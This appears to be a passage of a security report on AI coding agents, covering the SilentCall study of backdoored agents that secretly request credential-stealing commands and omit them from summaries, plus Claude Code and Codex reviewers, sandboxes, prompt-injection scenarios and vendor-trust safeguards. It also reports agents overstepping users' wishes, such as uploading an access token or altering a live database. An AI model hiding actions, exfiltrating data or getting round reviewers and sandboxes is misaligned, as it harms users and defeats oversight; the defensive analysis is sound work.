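In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents they had backdoored themselves. In at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, the agents did the job the user had asked for and also requested a command to send out the user's credentials. In the main tests, the agents' replies never mentioned the extra command. An unaltered model shown the same command in its conversation mentioned it more than 90 per cent of the time. A user who reads only the agent's summary would therefore not know that anything was wrong.

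The researchers compared four ways of detecting the backdoor.

| Method | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each action before it runs | The actions the agent requests | Caught every malicious command, and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones |
| Make the model's answers much more random than usual | The weights | Backdoored models requested the command in about 2 to 4 per cent of tries without the trigger; a clean model never did |
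| Measure how far training has moved the weights | The weights, the original model and a clean model trained the same way | Backdoored models had moved further than the clean one |
| Run standard safety and factuality tests | The tests and a clean model for comparison | Could not tell them apart |

The successful check used two AI models. A small, fast one screened every command, and a larger one read the conversation to decide whether the most suspicious commands fitted the user's request. The small model alone also caught every malicious command but wrongly flagged 16.35 per cent of legitimate ones. Even the two models' combined false-alarm rate of 1.73 per cent could be annoying, since a task with 300 legitimate commands would produce about five false alarms.

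Pallakonda and colleagues used only one malicious command, repeated in many conversations, so their perfect detection rate is weak evidence that their monitor would catch a more varied or better disguised attack. They also tested only shell commands. Such a monitor might stop an agent from uploading a password file, but it could easily miss a subtle flaw in a program the user asked the agent to write.

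### Could a state run an AI company as cover?

In April 2026 a European software developer set out a scenario in which a government sabotages customers' code through a coding agent. AI companies were making heavy losses, the developer reasoned, so they would eventually have to raise prices, and customers would look for something cheaper. A government could subsidise a cheap agent, much as governments have supported aircraft makers and airlines, and hide its role behind a shell company in the customer's own country. Once companies relied on the agent, the government could copy their source code and insert backdoors into their products.

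The developer does not think buying from American companies solves the problem. Hostile governments might own shares in those companies through intermediaries, and Europeans may not want to depend on the US government either. Running a downloaded model on its own machines would help a company keep its code private, but the company would still have to trust whoever trained the model.

This is speculation, and the developer doesn't name any AI company that does it. A government that secretly controlled a vendor would also have easier methods than training a backdoor into the model. It could send one customer a tampered update, or change the model's instructions on the server for that customer alone, and undo the change afterwards. A trained-in backdoor would go to everyone who used the model and remain in every copy of the weights.

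The developer also considers sabotage more likely in the software around the model, partly because training may be too unpredictable for anyone to plant malicious behaviour in the model itself. That reason no longer holds, because the *SilentCall* backdoor worked so reliably. But the conclusion is probably still right for a vendor that runs the model and updates the client. It is less convincing for a model that people download and run with somebody else's client, because its maker can't change anything after release. Any hidden behaviour would have to be in the weights or the files that come with them, where outsiders can at least look for it.

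A government could also sabotage software without an AI company. The developer cites the backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used set of compression tools, as evidence that such attempts already happen. Somebody contributed to the project for about two years, gained its maintainer's trust and then added malicious code, which was discovered in 2024. This approach costs far less than subsidising an AI vendor, but it reaches only the software that depends on one project. A low price would not be good evidence of a hidden sponsor either, since companies also cut prices to win customers.

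Developers can guard against this by reviewing all of an agent's code, as they would a contribution from a stranger on the internet. Agents write code much faster than people can read it, so reviewing it all would lose some of the speed that people use them for. A skilled saboteur could also make a deliberate flaw look like an ordinary mistake, and a tired reviewer might miss either. But reviewers don't need to know whether a flaw is deliberate to fix it. Checking who could open the administration page in R1's web application would have revealed the problem, whatever its cause.

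## Permission prompts, automatic reviewers and sandboxes

The monitor that caught the *SilentCall* backdoor checked every command before it ran. In Claude Code and Codex, the user or a second AI model can do the same, and a sandbox can limit what an approved command does.

### What Claude Code asks about

In manual mode, Claude Code runs some read-only commands without asking, such as those that list a folder or show which files have changed. Anthropic says commands that download web content still need the user's approval. Those commands could bring in hostile text or send out private data.

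Manual mode is one of six permission modes, which Anthropic presents as different trade-offs between convenience and oversight.

| Mode | What the client does |
|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before file edits and most commands |
| Accept edits | Edits files in the project folder without asking, and runs basic file commands there, such as copying and deleting |
| Plan | Lets the agent research and propose a plan, and normally blocks edits until the user approves it |
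| Auto | Sends most commands and network requests to an automatic reviewer |
| Don't ask | Refuses anything that would need a prompt, unless the user has allowed it in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Runs almost everything at once |

Users can add rules that allow an action, deny it or always require a prompt. If someone answers a prompt about a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the client usually saves a rule in a settings file inside the project. According to Anthropic, that rule applies to every later session in the repository, whereas permission to edit files expires when the session ends. Teams can also share rules through a project's settings, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. A deny rule applies in every mode, even when the user has turned prompts off.

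A project can carry settings, so a stranger might try to use a repository to relax the rules for anyone who opens it. Claude Code ignores a project setting that would start a session in auto mode or with permissions bypassed. Bypass mode is available only if the user enables it, in their own settings or when starting the client, or if their employer's settings do.

### Why people stop reading

Users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, gives Anthropic's newer figure of 97 per cent. People often answered so fast that they seemed to be clicking through, but they rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presented.

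A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of an agent's commands are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. The figure for plans is some evidence that people think harder when a question deserves it. But someone may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command. None of these figures measures how often people approve harmful actions, which matters most if the agent has been hijacked.

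Frequent prompts can also lead people to weaken their own protection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Codex asked for permission too often inside OpenAI, some users turned off all the limits. A sizable minority had saved a rule that allowed any command beginning with "python", a programming language, and such a command can do almost anything. One user had permanently approved starting another copy of Codex with no checks.

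### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. In August, it became the starting mode for people on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Since version 2.1.283, sessions in a terminal or in Visual Studio Code have started in auto mode on every plan. Anyone who had already chosen another mode keeps it unless they agree to switch.

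When the model requests an action, the client first looks for a matching rule, which usually determines whether the action is allowed. If no rule matches, the client allows the action if it only reads something or edits a file in the project folder. It sends almost everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, to the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the client goes back to asking the user.

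This order has exceptions. The reviewer has to approve changes to the client's own settings, Git's settings and the files that run when a terminal opens, even if a user's rule allows them. The client also asks the user the first time one of its file tools tries to read outside the project folder. When a session enters auto mode, the client suspends the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows every shell command, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage run without review.

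The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has requested, except simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision, and withholds the files and web pages the agent has read so that text planted in them can't reach the reviewer. If a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a web address and the agent tries to follow it, the reviewer can block the attempt without seeing the file, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent.

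Because the reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results of its actions, it can't always tell whether the agent looked something up or made it up. For example, the agent might cancel a job using a number the user never mentioned. But in Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching agents that went too far when it also saw the explanations and results. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

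A separate check on Anthropic's servers scans whatever the agent is about to read for prompt injections and adds a warning if it finds one. An attacker therefore has to mislead the agent despite any warning, and get it to take an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that has not read the planted text.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a quick check, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If this check flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

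| Test set | Size and source | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions | 10,000 from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code | Wrongly blocked 8.5% | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged later | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| Attempts to send private data out | 1,000 artificial examples, many of them disguised | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

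Readers can infer little about daily use from these rates without assuming how many actions are harmful. Suppose that 10,000 actions reach the reviewer, and either 10 (0.1 per cent) or 100 (1 per cent) are harmful.

| Harmful actions among 10,000 | Harmful ones blocked | Harmful ones allowed | Harmless ones blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that go beyond the user's wishes | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| 10 attempts to send data out | 9.4 | 0.6 | 40 |
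| 100 that go beyond the user's wishes | 83 | 17 | 40 |
| 100 attempts to send data out | 94 | 6 | 40 |

If only 10 actions are harmful, at least four out of five blocks interrupt legitimate work. This is tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once after a wrong block. The quick check alone would have wrongly blocked about 850 actions, which explains why Anthropic accepted missing more harmful actions to reduce interruptions.

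The 17 per cent figure comes from about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed, so it may leave out the subtlest ones. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

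The artificial data thefts are closer to what a hijacked agent would do, but they were a fixed set, and a real attacker can try again after a failure. Anthropic says it tuned the reviewer mainly to catch agents that make mistakes or take too much initiative, because it had real examples of those. The examples include an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to alter a live database.

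The rates are also out of date. Anthropic measured them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, but by November 2026 the default was Claude Sonnet 5.

Anthropic calls auto mode a big improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent without any checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every prompt carefully. Users approve more than 90 per cent of prompts, so probably few of them read every one carefully.

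Even a reviewer that never misjudged a request would miss some attacks. By default, the reviewer lets an agent install packages that the project already lists. If one of those packages is a hijacked release, like Cline's in February 2026, its hostile code runs during an installation that looks routine. A poisoned test file would also get through, because the command to run the tests looks the same whether or not they are hostile.

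### How Codex separates limits from approvals

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex has one setting for what commands can do and another for when the agent must ask for approval. The sandbox is on by default. In a project that uses version control, commands can normally change files in the project folder and temporary folders, but cannot use the network. The agent must ask before it goes beyond those limits.

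By default, Codex asks the user to approve requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. The user can instead hand these requests to an automatic reviewer called Auto-review, which changes who approves exceptions but doesn't loosen the sandbox. Claude Code's reviewer checks most commands, while Auto-review checks only requests to cross the boundary, along with some requests from add-ons and for new websites.

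Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times. The sample doesn't show how many of the seven refused actions were harmful, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

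In tests on artificial examples, Auto-review caught 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that tried to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. Including attempts to delete or tamper with data lowered the rate to 90.2 per cent, though Trębacz and colleagues thought many of the extra misses were not serious. It also caught 90.3 per cent of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Claude Code's reviewer caught 83 per cent, but we can't tell from these figures which reviewer is better, because OpenAI's cases were artificial and Anthropic's came from real work.

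The two companies also made opposite choices about what the reviewer should read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant results of its actions, and can look up missing details. It can therefore check where a job number came from, which Claude Code's reviewer often can't. But text an attacker has planted may reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

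OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and the company does not present it as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't meant to stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could do its harm inside the sandbox. For example, a backdoored model could write insecure code, and Codex would never send the edits for review because they stay in the project folder.

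### Running without approvals

Both clients can act without asking the user for permission. Claude Code's bypass mode gives no protection against prompt injection. Anthropic includes the word "dangerously" in the name of its command-line option and tells people to use the mode only in an isolated environment. The Nx malware could use it on computers where the owner had already accepted the mode.

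Claude Code keeps a few checks in bypass mode. It still asks before running a command that it recognises as deleting the user's home folder or the whole disk, and in a terminal session it refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. This could stop a crude wiper like the one planted in Amazon Q, but Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands. Users can also turn it off. Claude Code normally refuses to start in bypass mode from an administrator account on Linux and macOS, and employers can block the mode.

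Codex has separate settings for approvals and the sandbox, which makes it safer to work without prompts. If a user turns off approvals but leaves the sandbox on, the agent still can't act beyond the sandbox's limits. OpenAI also offers an option that removes both, but advises against using it. In Claude Code, by contrast, bypass mode loosens the sandbox unless the user has chosen stricter settings. Commands can then connect to servers that the user has not listed, and the agent can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without asking.

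### What a sandbox limits

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user or their employer turns it on. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows. On Windows itself, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox, while Codex has a sandbox for Windows too.

With the sandbox on, commands can change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder. They have no direct internet connection, so all their traffic goes through a proxy, a small program outside the sandbox that checks each server's name against a list of permitted ones, which starts empty. These limits apply to every program that a command starts, including code hidden in a test file or a newly installed package. Unlike the reviewer, the operating system does not have to recognise code as hostile to restrict it.

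The file limits also protect the network limits. A command that could edit the client's settings might add a hook, which the client would later run outside the sandbox with full network access. The sandbox therefore blocks changes to those settings, even when the settings are in the project folder.

By default, sandboxed commands can still read almost every file on the computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says the sandbox will stop a hijacked Claude Code from stealing the user's SSH keys, which many developers use to log in to servers. But Anthropic says elsewhere that commands can read credential files unless the user blocks access to those files, and that there is no ready-made list of files to block. By default, then, only the network limits protect the keys from theft. If the user allows access to a site where anyone can receive uploads, such as GitHub, an attacker may be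 able to collect the keys there.

Anthropic also reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in its own use. Prompts fall because the client can run sandboxed commands without asking. The figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many attacks were prevented, though people may read the remaining prompts more carefully.

#### Keeping credentials outside

An agent often needs a credential, for example to download code from a private repository. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of the real credential. When the command contacts a server that the user has approved for that credential, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. A hostile program that copied the placeholder would not get the real credential.

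The user has to set up this protection for each credential. On a Mac, it works for credentials stored as environment variables, but commands can't open a protected credential file at all, so tools that need the file stop working.

The vendors' cloud versions do more to protect credentials automatically. Claude Code on the web keeps the user's GitHub token outside the machine where the agent works and gives the agent a limited credential that only Anthropic's proxy accepts. The proxy checks what the agent is trying to do, such as which branch it is trying to change, before adding the real token. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs the project's software, then removes them before the agent starts. OpenAI says that Codex users on a personal computer can block the agent from reading chosen files.

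#### When the sandbox cannot start

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox depends on other programs that the user may not have installed. If one is missing, the client by default runs commands without the sandbox. A user who turned the sandbox on and never checked it might therefore have no protection. Anthropic provides a setting that makes the client exit instead, and recommends it for employers that require sandboxing.

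Some ordinary tools don't work in the sandbox, including Docker, which many developers use to run software in isolation. When a command fails there, the agent may ask to retry it outside the sandbox. The user decides in manual mode and the reviewer in auto mode, but a rule that already allows the command also allows the retry. Users can turn off these retries with a strict setting. They can also exempt particular tools from the sandbox, but those tools then run with the user's full rights.

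In July 2026, researchers reported weaknesses in coding agents' sandboxes. Anthropic has since tightened Claude Code's sandbox in several releases, though its documentation does not link the changes to those reports.

OpenAI requires Codex to work inside a sandbox when its own staff use it. Codex can reach expected sites, but needs approval before it contacts an unfamiliar one.

### Virtual machines and separate accounts

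Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so Anthropic considers it insufficient for an agent that works unattended and describes several ways to confine the whole client.

The lightest option is to run the client itself inside the same kind of sandbox, using a program that Anthropic still labels a research preview. A container goes further by giving the client its own files and network rules, but it shares the operating system's core with the rest of the computer. Anthropic publishes an example container with a firewall that blocks every connection the user has not approved.

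A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic rates it the strongest form of separation, because an intruder who took full control of the simulated computer would still need to break out of it to reach the real one. Each of Anthropic's cloud sessions runs in a virtual machine that the company manages, not on the owner's laptop, so the agent can't access the files there.

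A separate user account on the same computer is a simpler option. An agent running in a second account can't open files that only the owner's main account can read. The owner has to make sure that other accounts can't read the private files and that the second account has no administrator rights. A separate account is weaker protection than a virtual machine because both accounts use the same operating system, and a serious flaw in it could expose everything.

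Isolation protects only what the owner keeps out of the isolated space. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything available inside the container, including Codex's credentials. The agent normally needs write access to the project, so it could add hostile code that the owner later runs outside the isolated space. Isolation also doesn't reduce what the client sends to the model.

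### One hostile request, layer by layer

Suppose an agent reads a bug report containing planted text meant to make it send the owner's SSH key to an unfamiliar server. In Claude Code, the check on incoming material may notice the text and add a warning. The model may also ignore the text, as the stronger models usually did in Radware's tests. If neither defense works, the model requests actions to read the key and send it.

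The best way to stop the theft is to keep the agent from reading the file that holds the key. One way to do this is to run the agent in a virtual machine or a separate account that doesn't contain the key. On the owner's normal account, a Claude Code setting that is off by default stops the file tools from reading outside the project. When the sandbox is on, the setting also generally stops commands from reading the owner's home folder. Without the setting, in auto mode, the client asks the owner about the first read outside the project by a file tool, but the owner may already have permanently allowed such reads.

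If the agent can read the key, the attempt to steal it should be stopped when the agent tries to send it. In manual mode, the client shows the owner the command, which would send data to a server they don't know. A careful owner would refuse, but a tired one might approve it. In auto mode, the reviewer should block the command because its default rules forbid sending sensitive data to an outside server. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer missed 5.7 per cent of similar attempts.

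In the *AutoRedClaw* tests, planted text misled Claude Code roughly one time in six. At that rate, if the reviewer then missed 5.7 per cent of the attempts, about one attack in a hundred would succeed, assuming the two failures are unrelated. An attacker who made the theft look like part of the user's task could succeed more often.

With the sandbox on, the command also needs permission to reach the unfamiliar server. But in auto mode the same reviewer judges the command and the servers it needs together, so it could wrongly approve both at once. If the owner has turned on the strict list of permitted servers, the connection fails whatever the reviewer decides.

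In Codex's default setup, the sandbox blocks the connection and Codex asks the owner whether to make an exception, so the key's safety depends on how carefully the owner reads the request. If the owner has turned approvals off but kept the default sandbox, Codex doesn't ask, so the connection stays blocked and the key stays on the computer.

By default, Claude Code has the automatic reviewer decide whether to approve commands, and the sandbox is off. With these settings, if the reviewer approves a command that sends a key off the computer, nothing else in Claude Code will stop it.

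## Safeguards against the vendor itself

Anthropic writes Claude Code's permission prompts, supplies its automatic reviewer and decides when the client uses the sandbox. OpenAI has much the same control over Codex. An update from a dishonest vendor, or from an intruder able to publish one, could weaken any of these protections. The altered client could keep showing permission prompts but ignore the user's answers.

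Some safeguards don't depend on the vendor's honesty. An owner can restrict the whole client with controls outside it, delay installing new versions, check releases against their source code, inspect what the client sends, or run the model on their own computer.

### Limits from outside the client

The Claude Code client decides which commands to run in its sandbox, so an altered client could run all of them outside it. A virtual machine or a second user account avoids this weakness if the owner starts the client inside it. InfoQ (2026) describes a lighter option for Linux called Guardian Shell, which starts the agent within limits that the kernel enforces and requires no changes to the agent's code.

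Windows 11 now has a system called Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). An employer can limit what an agent may do with folders and network connections, and Windows enforces these limits independently of the agent, according to Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*. But Windows applies the limits when an agent requests a container, and a dishonest vendor could presumably release a client that never requests one. MXC therefore protects better against a misled model than against a rewritten client. It initially covers only a few agents, starting with GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Microsoft owns GitHub, so Copilot users would rely on one company for both the agent and its limits.

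Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) also describes stronger kinds of separation. An agent can have its own Windows account, so its actions can be told apart from the user's in the logs. Businesses can instead run it on a separate PC in Microsoft's cloud, which Microsoft says would limit any damage to a disposable machine. That is a little too optimistic, because the agent still needs the project and often some credentials, and a hostile client could steal those or add malicious code that the owner later runs elsewhere. A separate machine also costs money, and developers have to move their files and tools onto it.

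### Installing updates late

The blogger Jerry (2026) warns in *Your IDE Is the Endpoint Now* that an attacker who compromised a coding agent's vendor could reach every developer's machine in a company that uses the agent. Jerry advises companies to "pin" the agent, which means staying on a chosen version until they decide to change it.

Claude Code users can choose a "stable" update channel, which Anthropic says is typically about a week behind the latest release and skips releases with major faults. They can also turn off automatic updates or block updates entirely, and an employer can set a maximum version. These settings help as long as the installed client follows them, but a malicious version could ignore them. Anthropic also chooses what goes into the stable channel. Users who install Claude Code through a Linux package manager depend less on the client, because upgrading requires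 administrator rights that the client doesn't normally have.

Even if a user pins the client to one version, the vendor can still change the model on its servers, and a pinned copy of Claude Code in a business still fetches its remote settings.

An owner can instead have other software delay installing each release. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) lists tools that can do this for JavaScript packages, including pnpm and Yarn since September 2025 and npm since February 2026. Visual Studio Code and the Mac package manager Homebrew added delays in 2026, according to *Dependency cooldowns*.

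Delaying updates works well against stolen credentials. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used a maintainer's account or publishing token. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. Tassio (2026) recommends eight days, based on how long it took to detect malware in GitHub's advisory database. Few projects had adopted delays by spring 2026. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, adopted its delay feature in the first ten months, usually with a seven-day wait.

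The table applies two delays to cases from 2025 and 2026, assuming that the user's software could have enforced them.

| Release | Time until someone removed, replaced or exposed it | One-day delay | Seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions of the main Nx package | About 4 hours | Long enough | Long enough |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | Long enough | Long enough |
| Tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | About 11 hours | Long enough | Long enough |
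| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | About 31 hours | Too short | Long enough if AWS had withdrawn the release by then |
| Claude Code's hidden marker | 89 days | Too short | Too short |

Waiting to install a release helps only if someone finds the problem and withdraws the release before the wait ends. AWS replaced the tainted version of Amazon Q days before it warned the public. If a vendor replaces a bad release without withdrawing it, software that waits for every version to reach a certain age will still install the bad one, then delay the fix. A function that the vendor hides well can also go undetected for longer than any practical delay, as the marker did.

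Delaying the installation of new releases gives security companies time to examine them, even if every ordinary user waits. These companies check new packages automatically, and StepSecurity flagged Cline's release within minutes. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers, which would be a strong objection if only victims discovered malicious releases.

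More seriously, delaying updates also delays security fixes. Once a vendor publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and users who wait remain exposed to it. The usual compromise is to delay routine releases and install urgent fixes at once. This works if someone at the user's company reads security notices and can judge them. It protects less against a dishonest vendor, which could describe a harmful release as an urgent fix.

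### Signatures and source code

Since version 2.1.89, Anthropic has published a signed list of checksums with each release of Claude Code. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Users can use the list to confirm that their copy of the program is the one Anthropic released. This check can detect tampering by anyone without Anthropic's signing key, such as a download site, but not a harmful program signed by Anthropic itself or by an intruder who can use the key.

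Malwarebytes advises developers in sensitive environments to record the checksums and versions of their AI clients. These records could help expose a targeted attack. If two companies had the same version for the same type of computer but different checksums, at least one would have an unexpected file. Comparing checksums wouldn't reveal a change made through remote settings.

Software can also compare each release's publication record with those of earlier releases. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that refuses a version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one. It would probably have refused Cline 2.3.0, which had no provenance record. But the rule can block security fixes. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages under it, 16 failed, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Santos-Grueiro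 also found that pnpm flagged 17 malicious releases, but that attackers could have got 15 of them past the rule by adding evidence of origin. A vendor that controls its own publishing system could easily add such evidence.

Reproducible builds provide a stronger check. Developers build a finished program from source code, and details such as the time of the build can make two copies differ even when the source is the same. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone with the same source and tools gets an identical file. If an outsider's copy matches the vendor's, the vendor hasn't added anything that is missing from the source.

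Building the program from its public source code and comparing the result with the vendor's package would have exposed Cline's unauthorised release, because the intruder added the installation command to the package and not to the source code. It would not have exposed the Amazon Q wiper, which the intruder put in Amazon's public repository. An outsider following Amazon's release process would have built the same hostile program, so somebody also has to read the source code.

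An open-source client such as Cline is easier to inspect because developers can read its code without taking the program apart. They can also build their own copy without automatic updates or unwanted functions. A company that does this has to review the vendor's later changes and add the security fixes itself. If it still uses the vendor's model, the vendor continues to receive the company's code and can change how the model behaves.

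### Inspecting network traffic

A company can record each request a client sends by routing the client's traffic through a proxy. The traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it, which requires installing the proxy's certificate on each computer. The proxy can also block connections to unexpected destinations.

Malwarebytes recommends capturing complete requests in a test environment and looking for hidden markers, including unusual characters. Such a test could have revealed Claude Code's marker, but only if the tester had used one of the server addresses that activated it.

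Inspecting traffic through a proxy works best for catching data that has no reason to leave the computer or that is going to an unfamiliar server. It works poorly when the vendor wants the customer's source code, because the client already sends much of that code to the vendor so the model can work on it. A harmful command could also look like any other response from the model. The proxy also becomes a target, since it can read everything that passes through it, including passwords.

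### Running the model locally

Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models on their own machines. With an open-source client and a local model, the agent can work without sending the owner's code to a vendor. Once the model is downloaded, nobody can remotely change it, withdraw it or give one customer a different version. The owner can even run the agent with the computer disconnected from the internet.

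None of this removes a backdoor trained into the weights. The backdoor is part of the downloaded model, which will respond to its trigger on the owner's computer as it would on a server. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency (NCSC-NZ), warns that pre-trained models may already be compromised. Disconnecting the computer from the internet would keep a backdoored model from sending out passwords, but the model could still write a security hole into a product that the owner later ships.

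Outsiders can examine downloaded weights, although methods for finding backdoors added in training still miss many kinds. Because the weights stay the same, other researchers can reproduce a problem that one of them finds. If the model runs on the vendor's server, the vendor could change it before anyone else has reproduced the problem.

Large models need expensive hardware, so an individual may have to use a small one. That could make prompt injection easier, since only the smallest model failed Radware's tests. The owner also becomes responsible for updates and for any checks the vendor's servers used to perform.

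### What deters a vendor

No combination of these checks would reliably expose a vendor that carefully hid an attack, so users also depend on the vendor having reasons not to attack them. A vendor that did attack them would risk being discovered and losing its customers, and the people involved could be prosecuted under computer-misuse laws. It would also need employees to build the harmful function and keep quiet about it.

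The hidden marker shows that discovery can harm a vendor even when the function is fairly harmless. eWeek's *China's Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) points out that Alibaba's ban showed how quickly a disputed warning can change a company's software policy, though it did not confirm China's technical claims. The ban may have done Anthropic little harm, since its terms already excluded users in China, but a similar reaction from American or European banks would do far more.

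The same case gives less reason to rely on staff. Some of Anthropic's engineers knew about the marker for months, yet the public learned of it from outsiders. Employees might be more willing to expose a function that stole customers' files, but they would first have to understand its purpose.

Deterrence also weakens when a vendor targets only a few people. Suppose outsiders closely examine one in every 10,000 copies of a client. If a million copies contained a harmful function, they would examine about 100 of those copies. If the vendor sent it to only 20 people, the chance of their examining any of those copies would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. Comparing checksums could make detection more likely, but not if the vendor used its server to change the agent's behaviour for those 20 people.

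A government order can remove much of the remaining risk to a vendor that attacks its users, because the government might require secrecy and would be unlikely to prosecute people for obeying. An intruder inside the company has even less reason to hold back, because the intruder doesn't stand to lose the vendor's reputation or customers. The people who published through Amazon and Cline, for example, did not have to consider how an attack would harm those companies.

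### The American ban on Kaspersky

In June 2024 the US Department of Commerce banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already in use there. Like a coding agent, antivirus software can read private files and receives frequent updates, and its users have to trust a company they can't easily check.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) concludes that someone could use Kaspersky's products strategically to harm the United States, though it does not dispute that they could catch viruses. It gives three main reasons for this conclusion.

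- Kaspersky was under Russian jurisdiction and had to comply with requests from Russia's security service, which the company did not dispute.
- Its software ran in the core of the operating system, with access to everything on the computer, and could collect sensitive data and send it to servers within Russia's reach.
- The company could install malicious software, or withhold updates from chosen customers and leave them open to attack.

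The department was also concerned that other companies built Kaspersky's code into their own products, so customers might not know they were running it.

Kaspersky denied that it could deliberately obtain sensitive data about Americans, and offered to change its American staffing and add technical safeguards. The department replied that managers could change internal policies at will, that engineers could design weaknesses into the source code, and that the new measures would not stop the company from withholding updates. It concluded that only a complete ban would remove the risk.

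The published decision is based on what Kaspersky could do and what Russia could make it do. It does not cite a case in which the company had misused its software on an American computer, though part of the reasoning is confidential. On the day it announced the ban, the government separately put three Kaspersky companies on a trade blacklist, accusing them of cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024).

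Much of this reasoning would apply to coding agents. An agent normally can't reach the core of the operating system, but the user's permissions give it access to most of what a spy would want. The American rules cover companies controlled by foreign adversaries, a category that includes China, so they could be used against Trae or Qoder but not Claude Code. Another government could make the same argument about American agents.

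Nearly every vendor is under some government's jurisdiction, can change its internal policies and can withhold updates. If those facts alone justified a ban, they would justify banning most foreign software. The case against Kaspersky was stronger because the department also cited Russia's record of cyberattacks and laws that compelled the company to help the Russian government.

The ban also created a problem, because Americans could legally keep using Kaspersky's software but would no longer receive its updates after 29 September 2024. The department gave them about three months to switch.

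### Official advice on work and government computers

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations never to grant agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. A coding agent with all the permissions of a developer who can change live systems would go against this advice.

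The agencies also recommend isolating agents, giving each one its own identity and keeping logs where the agent can't alter them. They advise organisations to allow only approved versions of tools and check them regularly. These measures would limit the damage from a hostile update. But the agencies also advise getting outside components from trusted sources and keeping them up to date, so an organisation still has to decide how long to test an update before approving it. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to give agents only the permissions they need and to have people approve high-impact actions.

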